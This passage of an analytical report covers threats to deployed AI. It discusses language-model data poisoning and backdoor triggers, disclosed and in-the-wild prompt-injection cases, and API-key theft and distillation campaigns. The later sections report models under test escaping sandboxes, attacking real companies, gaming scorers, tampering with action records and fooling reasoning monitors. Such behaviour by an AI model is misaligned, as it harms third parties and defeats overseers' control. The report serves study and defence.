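One plausible reason is that the planted behaviours differed. A preference for Boeing affects ordinary answers, so ordinary fine-tuning may remove it. Clean examples don't contain a backdoor's trigger, so fine-tuning on them may do little to remove the backdoor. If that is right, the attacks most likely to survive fine-tuning are also the hardest to notice. But the studies used different models, training data and measures of success, and *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to poisoning also depends on how far training has progressed. Neither trend is a safe basis for predicting what would happen in a model hundreds of times larger.

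### Screening the data

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned documents before the developer inspects the data and the trained model. That helps, but the developer still has to find nearly all of the poisoned documents. If an attacker gets 2,500 of them into the training data and a filter removes 90%, 250 remain.

Screening can also fail because an inspector cannot always judge a piece of data by itself. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 examples that carried a hidden tendency to answer in German, although none contained a German word. The model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the new model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned a certain name, and never otherwise. Twenty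 times as many poisoned examples, with no clean ones, produced German at most 4% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast. In the poisoned examples, the name always appears with the same kind of task, so the model could associate the German with either one. Clean examples of that task without the name resolve the ambiguity, and the name becomes the trigger. The researchers present this as a simplified hypothesis. It doesn't explain why, in another small model, a large enough number of poisoned examples worked without any clean ones.

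The effect was weaker with a harmful trait. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming the criteria used to grade its work, under an instruction that asked for this. A model trained on them alone gave misaligned answers (harmful ones that its developers didn't intend) 6.7% of the time under that instruction, compared with 4.3% for the model without this training. When the poisoned examples made up a fifth of a mixed set, the rate was 15.7%. Under a normal instruction it stayed at about 4.5%, so a standard safety test would have missed the change.

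Clarke's team tested only a simple classifier of handwritten digits and two small language models, and tested the language models only in fine-tuning. Unrelated clean data had little or no effect in most tests. Nobody has yet shown that the effect occurs in pretraining, where the clean data is far more varied. Balcells Obeso and colleagues likewise showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model.

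### Signatures and bills of materials for models

Companies that buy ordinary software have several ways to check where it came from, and much of this carries over to AI models in form. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file. A bill of materials lists the components of a product. They establish less about a model than about a program:

| Check | What it establishes for ordinary software | What it establishes for a trained model |
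|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | The key holder approved this file, and nobody has changed it since | The same, for the file of weights |
| Bill of materials | Which components the program contains, so that users can look up known flaws | Which datasets, earlier models and tools went into it, but not what it learned from them |
| Rebuilding from source | That the program matches its published source code, if the build is repeatable | Little in practice, because it needs all the data and a full training run, which may not give identical weights |
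| Expert inspection | Often, whether the code contains malicious instructions | Not whether the weights contain a backdoor |

Accepting only signed models would protect the grid company from the earlier example against an intruder who swaps the file on its way from the vendor, but not against one who poisoned the training data a year earlier, because the vendor would sign the resulting model in good faith. Attackers have also distributed malicious code in properly signed updates to ordinary software. But investigators can then find and remove that code, while the owner of a poisoned model may have to train a new one.

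A bill of materials is most useful after somebody discovers that a dataset is poisoned, because it shows which models used that dataset. It is much less useful beforehand, since an entry for a web collection may be accurate without revealing 250 poisoned pages among hundreds of millions. A more basic difficulty, from Clarke's results, is that the same examples can be nearly harmless in one training set and create a backdoor in another, so a certificate that a dataset is safe would hold only for the mixture in which it was tested.

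Better records could still make poisoning harder. Graf and colleagues propose that developers treat comments separately from the main text of a page and give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. Hu and colleagues also recommend vetting sources but consider it more practical to check and restrict an agent's actions, which also limits the damage from prompt injection.

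## Reported attacks on AI systems in use

The experiments on inputs and training data took place with permission, mostly on test systems. There is less public evidence about attacks on real products, and it varies in what it proves. When researchers disclose a flaw in a product, it is fairly certain that the flaw existed, but not that anyone used it to do harm. An attack in the wild, meaning one on real targets that hadn't agreed to it, shows that somebody had the means and a motive. Governments and companies sometimes also name the attacker, but they usually don't publish enough evidence for outsiders to check the claim.

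### Flaws that researchers disclosed

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. An outsider could get the assistant to leak a company's internal data by emailing one of its employees. The attack was a "zero-click" indirect prompt injection, meaning the victim didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

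Similar problems appeared in the same product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, 18 months later. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even need to open the email"), reported on 3 December that it had three zero-click flaws, together called ReLeak. Tamilselvan (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft*, describes a chain of three steps that used an unread email to extract confidential information. The difference matters to defenders because fixing one step is enough to break a chain, whereas independent flaws must each be fixed.

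Reports also differ on whether ReLeak was an attack. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, calls it a campaign to steal data from victims, while Antipov and Tamilselvan report the discovery of flaws. A headline is poor evidence of a campaign, so ReLeak should be classed as a disclosure unless somebody identifies a victim. Its resemblance to EchoLeak suggests that Microsoft closed one route in 2025 without fixing the underlying weakness, as one would expect from David C's account of prompt injection.

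Within about ten days in July 2026, four research teams published ways to break AI agents, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026). The targets included a browser assistant and an agent's memory. The company Manifold Security found that any other extension installed in the same browser could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users who had let the assistant act without asking, because the assistant would then read the data silently.

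That attacker needs more than EchoLeak's did, because the victim must first install a malicious extension, or have an extension that somebody later takes over, whereas anyone can send an email. But people install extensions without much thought, and few would expect a shopping tool to gain the powers of an AI assistant in the same browser. Constantin presents all four findings as research, so they are evidence of what an attacker could have reached, not evidence that anyone suffered a loss.

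Flaws in the ordinary software around an agent can be just as costly. *Critical x402 SDK Flaw Could Let Malicious APIs Drain AI Agents*, published by The Hacker News (2026), describes three flaws in payment software that lets agents buy online services. One could have let a dishonest seller take the full balance of an agent that signs payments automatically. The developers have patched all three. A model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented such a loss, because the flaw was in the payment code.

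### Prompt injection in the wild

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals are developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. People seldom build tools they don't expect to use or sell, so this is good evidence of intent, but it isn't evidence that the tools work or that anyone has fallen victim to them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, provides firmer evidence. A Russian-speaking criminal actor that had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology companies began targeting the AI industry. It planted instructions in a system that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations, which caused the system to reveal the credentials it held. These included the vendor's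 API keys (passwords that let a program use a paid service) for several model providers.

The same actor then used similar techniques to attack roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to get one failed. Anthropic does not say how many of these companies lost anything. It reports that several other actors used prompt injection to steal keys from services built on LiteLLM, software that connects a product to many models.

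Participants in the prompt injection contests were playing for prizes, which left doubt about whether criminals would use the same attacks. These cases partly resolve that doubt, because a criminal found an agent that held something worth selling and obtained it by controlling some of the text the agent read. They also help explain why prompt injection ranks low in OWASP's incident count, since an attack on one company's private evaluation system may never reach a public database.

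### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to its customers' agents

In early December 2026, Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud computing provider, was found to be sending hostile instructions to AI agents through its official command-line tool. According to *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents*, from The Hacker News (2026), a developer who posts as ZengLeiPro was using an agent to run routine queries through the tool. After about an hour, some queries returned a request in English for the agent to provide the user's login name and public internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own task and operating instructions.

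Alibaba Cloud confirmed on 2 December that it had sent the text. It said the text was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by an agent's heavy use, and that it would use the details only for security purposes. It promised to stop sending countermeasures as prompts. The developer supplied no details, and no evidence has emerged that any other agent did.

The company's admission makes this one of the best-documented cases of prompt injection outside a laboratory. However, its explanation that heavy use triggered the text is incomplete, because the developer could also trigger it with a single request. The developer ran the tests on one machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the results.

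A threat model that covers only web pages and emails from strangers would have missed this attack, because the text came through a genuine tool over a connection with a valid security certificate. Like a signature on a model's weights, the certificate establishes who sent something but not whether it is safe to obey.

### Stolen keys and compromised software

AI developers rely on a great deal of software written by others, and attackers have used it against them. In December 2022 the maintainers of PyTorch, a toolkit that many developers use to train models, warned that its test version had installed a malicious package for several days. In this ordinary software supply-chain attack, the package collected files and system details from the machines of people who downloaded it.

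By 2026 access to AI models had become worth stealing for its own sake. Anthropic describes a market in which brokers sell stolen API keys to unauthorised resellers, who replace each key as it runs out. A thief can also use a key to run attacks that the owner is billed and blamed for. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A lone hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

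Some of the thieves pose as suppliers. One group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and installed software that stole their Anthropic login details. Others stole credentials by offering programs that imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Anthropic says that in the ShinyHunters and evaluation-system cases, the thieves took the keys from its customers and never got into Anthropic's own systems. That is reassuring about the model weights, but less so for a utility that buys an AI assistant, because the utility is in the same position as the customers whose keys were stolen.

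### Physical attacks on data centres

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks disrupted cloud services in the region.

The strikes hit general cloud facilities, which serve many businesses with no connection to AI. They show that a war can hit the computers that run deployed AI systems, but not that anyone targeted a site because of its AI. The result may be the same for an operator, since an assistant hosted in a single region stops working when that region goes down. RAND's scale covers only theft, so it doesn't measure this risk.

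### Who tries to misuse a deployed model

The Anthropic report is also the most detailed public account of who tries to misuse a model. Its cases involve suspected state groups, criminals, commercial spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. Most of them wanted to use Claude against somebody else, and attacked the model itself only in the sense that they got around Anthropic's limits on its use.

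The hackers among them varied widely in resources. Anthropic links Midnight Blizzard, a group associated with Russian intelligence, to an operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Another operation targeted about 50 organisations and included two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, China. The hacktivist with the stolen keys targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. After breaking into an energy company, ShinyHunters affiliates claimed that they could control the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes, but Anthropic's account does not confirm this.

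Anthropic concludes that an attack's sophistication no longer indicates who is behind it, because AI does work that once required a team. If so, that is another sign that RAND's 2024 scores for the lower classes are now too low. But the cases don't fully support this conclusion. Anthropic also reports that the attackers relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, and that people still chose the targets. An attacker who can compromise many easy targets at once can't necessarily break into a well-defended one.

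Some of the misuse needed no jailbreak. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those for an ordinary role-play product, and the fraud wasn't visible within any one conversation. An investigator who can see the whole account is much more likely to detect such fraud than a filter that examines one exchange at a time, which has little chance of catching it.

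Apart from one distillation case, nobody in the report used Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Anthropic credits its stronger safeguards, which probably contributed, since employees of the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up on extracting hacking skills from Fable and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's product expressly because the safeguards there were weaker. But Anthropic released Fable to the public only in June 2026, after most of the period covered by the report had passed. The Zhipu case also suggests that strong safeguards on one model lead some attackers to switch to another, which helps the developer more than it helps everyone else.

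### The distillation campaigns

The largest campaigns on record involve distillation, and they have also received the most official attention. On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad) of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024 from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to the agencies, distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI, and the Chinese government is likely aware of it.

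The advisory followed earlier accusations. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) named three of the companies. In April, a White House memo by Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a similar charge against China. Kratsios argued that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

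Anthropic's September report has much more detail about Claude than the advisory does. Its list of companies overlaps with the agencies' list without matching it:

| Company | Accused in the agencies' advisory | Exchanges with Claude, reported in February 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes | None reported | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Yes | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
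| DeepSeek | Yes | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | None reported | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| MiniMax | Yes | Over 13 million | Accused, no count |
| StepFun | Yes | None reported | Not accused |
| Xiaomi | No | None reported | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | No | None reported | Accused, no count |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, compared with more than 16 million in February. Distillation may have grown that fast, but Anthropic may also have become better at detecting it. The counts also cover periods of different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high if Moonshot's campaign ran for the full three months.

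The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much capability a company copied. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek sent Claude some of their own customers' requests and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, and Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of the answers for training.

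Those customers are the clearest victims. Their requests contained live passwords and internal documents from Chinese companies, and in one case login details for a Russian government database. They had trusted one company with this material, but it ended up with an American competitor whose investigators could read it. Xiaomi also sent Claude its own users' conversations, including names and contact details. Anyone who chooses a model because of where it stores data is assuming that the seller actually runs that model, and few threat models include that assumption.

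### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence. According to its February post, it relied on network addresses, data attached to requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, and it traced some accounts to individual researchers. This is a reasonable basis for attribution, but Anthropic holds the data, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

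The advisory isn't fully independent support. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies cite industry disclosures. One of the advisory's more striking details, that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours, had already appeared in Anthropic's February post. SecureWorld also points out that the agencies present no direct evidence that the Chinese state directed the campaigns. The agencies infer that the government was likely aware of them, which is a weaker claim than sponsorship.

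The advisory also contains a timing error. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1, released in early 2025, and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released later versions of both its models, so the agencies may have merged several campaigns into one. The list for Moonshot also includes a model that OpenAI allows anyone to download. These errors don't refute the main accusation, which rests on several companies' reports, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly which company copied which models.

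China rejected the accusation the next day. Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, told the US to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment. The Ministry of Commerce called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if the US used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Writing in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) add in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies provided no evidence.

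That last complaint is partly fair, because the advisory consists mostly of conclusions. But the official replies defend distillation in general and don't address the specific conduct at issue, the use of false accounts and hidden resellers.

### What the agencies advise AI companies to do

The agencies recommend that AI companies watch for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, share what they find with each other and with cloud providers, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, describes this as treating a model's output as a route by which secrets can leak.

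Altering answers is the most contentious of these. For example, a company might give a suspected distiller less detailed reasoning or a different correct explanation, to make the answers less useful for training. SecureWorld reports that the agencies want companies to do this without telling the account holder, because a distiller who knew would switch accounts. They make an exception for safety researchers and outside evaluators, whom companies should inform.

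Giving worse answers to suspected distillers protects the provider but puts honest customers at some risk. A business that sends large numbers of similar requests can look like a distiller, and if the provider gets it wrong, the business receives worse answers without knowing it. This would be more serious for a power company whose assistant analyses equipment faults around the clock than for a marketing firm, so the power company should ask its vendor in advance whether the policy could apply to it. Alibaba Cloud's countermeasure is an example of the risk, since it affected a developer whose queries seem to have been ordinary.

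Distillers spread their requests over many providers, so no company sees a whole campaign. The companies could share information, but they are competitors, and SecureWorld notes that the agencies don't specify who would organise the sharing or what legal protection participants would have.

### Is breaking the terms of use an attack?

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, calls "distillation attacks" a "horrible term" in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. Lambert agrees that some Chinese companies are abusing access to American models and that providers should stop them, but would call this jailbreaking or abuse. Lambert objects that distillation is a standard technique that academics and small companies depend on, and that the term will make all of it sound criminal.

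American companies also distil their competitors' models. Interconnects quotes Elon Musk's testimony, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's technology. This lends some support to China's charge of a double standard. The Chinese ministry's own example, that American companies distil Chinese models, is weaker where those models are openly published, because nobody needs a false account to use them.

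Whether distillation is illegal in the US depends mostly on how the distiller got access. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a legal commentary from July, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that distillation isn't theft. Copyright doesn't cover text that a model wrote by itself, patents are a poor fit, and answers that any customer can buy are hardly trade secrets. Breaking a website's terms also generally isn't a crime under the main US hacking law, because the Supreme Court narrowed that law in 2021. But a distiller who returns under a false name after the provider has cut off access may well be breaking it. Sokhansanj cites a case in which an appeals court upheld the hacking convictions of people who had used others' credentials on a public website.

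Two of Sokhansanj's supporting points have since weakened. In the trade-secret argument, Sokhansanj accepted that the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but wrote that there was no evidence of this. In September, Anthropic reported that Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek had all extracted reasoning that it tries to withhold. Sokhansanj also doubted how much distillation matters, because DeepSeek had one of China's best models after only 150,000 known exchanges with Claude. Anthropic later counted about 80 times as many exchanges by DeepSeek in two weeks.

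Even so, nobody outside the companies knows how much these exchanges improved the Chinese models. Anthropic says its own experiments found large gains from fewer exchanges than the distillers collected, but it has an interest in that result. Sokhansanj sensibly proposes that CAISI measure the effect. The answer would matter for safety as well as trade. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, research suggests that distillation can pass on a model's abilities while weakening its safeguards.

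For a threat model, what the provider loses matters more than how the law classifies the act. The provider wants to protect capabilities that were expensive to develop, and the attacker is a customer who lies about their identity or purpose. Calling this an attack is reasonable when the customer uses stolen keys or evades a ban, but hard to justify when a university group trains a small model on a few thousand answers, even if both have broken the same clause of the contract.

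### Why incident counts mislead

Anyone who estimates risk from published incidents is looking at what remains after several stages of loss. If attackers make *N* attempts, a share *s* succeeds, somebody notices a share *d* of the successes, and somebody publishes a share *p* of those, the number of successful attacks on the public record is

$$R = N \times s \times d \times p$$

If five attacks on AI assistants become public in a year, the number that succeeded could be 20 or could equally be 200. It would be 20 if there were 1,000 attempts, 2% succeeded, and victims noticed half of the successes and published half of those. It would be 200 if there were 10,000 attempts with the same success rate, and victims noticed a tenth of the successes and published a quarter of those. Laboratory tests give some idea of the success rate, but hardly anybody knows how many attempts are made, what share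 of successes victims notice, or what share of those they publish.

Detection is probably the biggest obstacle to reporting prompt injection. An assistant that leaks a file uses its normal permissions, so the user may see nothing unusual, whereas victims of ordinary extortion at least receive a demand for money. Better detection also produces misleading trends, since the number of reported attacks doubles if defenders notice twice as many, even when attackers' activity hasn't changed.

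Many attacks that are noticed are never made public, because companies fear lawsuits and embarrassment and intelligence agencies protect their sources. The Alibaba Cloud case became public because one developer complained on a forum, and a less curious user might have attributed the errors to a fault.

Most of those who publish reports of attacks have something to gain. Security companies find flaws in the kind of product they offer to protect, and more alarming findings bring them better publicity. In its February post, Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it has consistently supported. Microsoft had a reason to report that EchoLeak harmed nobody. These incentives don't make the reports false, and companies that see the traffic are often the only ones who could write them, but the incentives affect which incidents companies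 choose and how they describe them.

Selection can distort even a careful report. Anthropic says that its cases are the most notable and novel ones and "aren't typical misuse", so their proportions can't show whether spies or fraudsters are more common. It also sees only activity on its own models. Several news stories about one disclosure, as with ReLeak, can make it look like a trend.

Between July and November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web addresses and fake credentials that raise an alarm when someone uses them. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that outsiders opened some of the addresses and tried some of the credentials. Dragos took this as evidence that attackers had compromised some providers, and that some companies selling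 access to models through online marketplaces had read customers' prompts without permission.

Dragos sells security services, so it too benefits from an alarming result. But it knew how many credentials it had planted, and it didn't have to wait for a victim to notice or disclose a theft. The test still gives only a minimum count of thefts, because a thief who copied a prompt but never tried the credentials in it would not have set off an alarm.

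## Incidents in which the model itself broke into other systems

In most published threat models, the attacker is a person or an organisation, and the AI system is either the target or has been tricked into helping. OWASP's list included "rogue agents", but much of the evidence for such behaviour came from simulations. For example, Anthropic had described staged scenarios in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, and stressed that these weren't real incidents.

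In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that models under test had attacked organisations that had no part in the tests. No outsider had hijacked the models, and nobody had told them to attack those organisations. Some people therefore began to treat models as possible insiders, meaning people or components that could misuse their authorised access.

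All the incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The testers had switched off some of the safeguards in the released products to measure what the models could do without them.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, in July. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model. They were working on 898 exercises, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but agents got around both restrictions and shared their discoveries on an improvised message board. They obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and gained administrator access to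 one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. They were mostly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the exercises, so that they could fake success on impossible ones. The effort was pointless because OpenAI wasn't running the check they were trying to fool.

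OpenAI was slow to understand the intrusion. One of its teams had noticed messages between agents and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant these were. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own models four days later. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Because the victim reported this case first, it is hard to believe it was a publicity stunt, though the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected one behind the summer's disclosures.

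### The misconfigured tests at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases among 141,006 test runs. All three involved a test environment built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

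- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target. It did so in four separate runs and reached several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The model then used credentials from one of them, which belonged to a security company, to get further into that company's systems.
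- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Neither of the two victims Anthropic could reach had noticed anything. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. A much wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also attacked a real website from Irregular's environment, again because of a shared name. One contractor's mistake therefore exposed the public to attacks by two developers' models.

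### The UK AI Security Institute's test

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused to approve it. AISI found no resulting harm and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it on 28 July.

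Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%), since both of Sol's actions came from the same run. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and reused, so 21% may overstate how often Mythos 5 would start such behaviour unprompted. The figure also can't be compared with Anthropic's few cases in 141,006 runs, because Anthropic counted runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did.

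The conditions of the three sets of tests differed in ways that matter for explaining them:

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three cases | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Safeguards | Product safeguards and reasoning monitors not applied | Product filters and monitoring off, safety training kept | Developers' cybersecurity filters off |
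| Limits in the instructions | Use only the specified flaw | None on where to search | Target networks named, but no rules for using the internet |
| Discovery | Hugging Face's disclosure and an OpenAI security alert | Later search of records | Alert about unusual data transfers |

### What the testers changed

OpenAI took the research model out of use and delayed some training of new models. It now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as Sol when that model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

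Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and added a filter that blocks escape attempts as they happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also sets rules for outside testers, who should allow no internet access by default and confirm that each exercise has a solution. Testers should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), since a description can turn out to be false. The same post lists "Anthropic's own models breaking out of its systems" as a security risk, along with theft of the weights. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's in October.

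AISI will now require a justification for internet access in each test. It is also introducing live monitoring, because general network security detected the July activity only after it had happened.

### Adversary, faulty component or badly built test

The model in these incidents could be an adversary, a faulty component, or a capable tool in a badly built test. If it is an adversary, it should pursue its own aims, hide its actions from its overseers, or behave worse when it believes nobody is watching. If it is faulty, other models should do better in the same test. If the test was the problem, the same model should behave well with accurate instructions and proper safeguards.

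In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the test, calling its cases "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model. An early critic guessed instead, in *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, that Claude had rationalised what it was doing. By September, Anthropic largely agreed, finding that its models had misread evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had pursued the task recklessly. It also admitted that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

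The best evidence for this change of mind came from restarting the models partway through the recorded runs and altering what they saw. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when it saw signs that the attack was unauthorised, so better instructions would probably have helped. Mythos 5 mostly carried on when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model had originally stopped by itself, which Anthropic called encouraging in July, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

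Other experiments show that both the test setup and the choice of model affected behavior. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. A sealed environment would have prevented Anthropic's cases, but it wouldn't have made Mythos 5 less reckless. And OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that OpenAI had tested and believed was sealed.

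Training that rewards cheating is a plausible source of the fault. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems, while the same model without that training misbehaved less. OpenAI also saw cheating and unauthorised messages between agents increase during a training run that contributed to its research model.

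There is also some evidence, though weaker, that the models acted as adversaries. Anthropic found no concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task, but its analysis didn't cover AISI's test, in which Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless after somebody challenged it in public. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that at least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small trial falsifications. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. Some agents risked their own exercises to gather information for the others, which would be odd if they were only trying to finish their assigned tasks. OpenAI's explanation is that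 it had trained agents to collaborate, and they also did so in settings where it hadn't allowed collaboration.

Critics find such explanations too reassuring. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that OpenAI thinks the problem is "mostly prosaic". In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the independent investigators calls the attack a "major warning shot". OpenAI used the same phrase, so the disagreement is more about what kind of problem the attack revealed than about how serious it was.

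On the present evidence, these models are best described as faulty components, and bad tests made the fault much more dangerous. This assessment could change, because much of the evidence depends on the models' own written reasoning. Anthropic found that monitors reading this reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because they accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. METR had only six days on OpenAI's premises and couldn't run the research model. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although Sol had taken part in the attack it was investigating, and METR couldn't rule out that Sol had misled it.

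It matters which reading is right because testing can find many faults in a component, but an adversary could behave well in every test and wait to attack.

### Nadella's proposal

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks, "not because they are necessarily malicious" but because any capable actor with access can make mistakes or be compromised. Nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights, so a provider's assurances aren't enough. The controls on what a model can reach and do must therefore be outside the model.

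*Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) lists seven principles. No important outcome should depend on a single model, and no model should check its own work. Every meaningful action should leave a record that nobody can alter. Companies should keep testing whole systems, decide for themselves what a model may do, and run audits that don't rely on the model under review. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. Companies should tell those affected when something goes wrong.

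A year earlier, Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) warned that agents could turn against their users, but it still advised organisations to treat AI "as a teammate, not a threat". Microsoft would gain if customers followed Nadella's advice, because it sells software for managing identities and permissions. The advice is still sound, and it resembles the limits that David C recommended against prompt injection.

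### How far the comparison with human insiders holds

The insider comparison works well for access controls. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, points out that a brilliant analyst doesn't get signing rights on the treasury account, because ability and permission are separate questions. That restriction works whether the analyst is dishonest, careless or deceived, and it would work equally well on a model.

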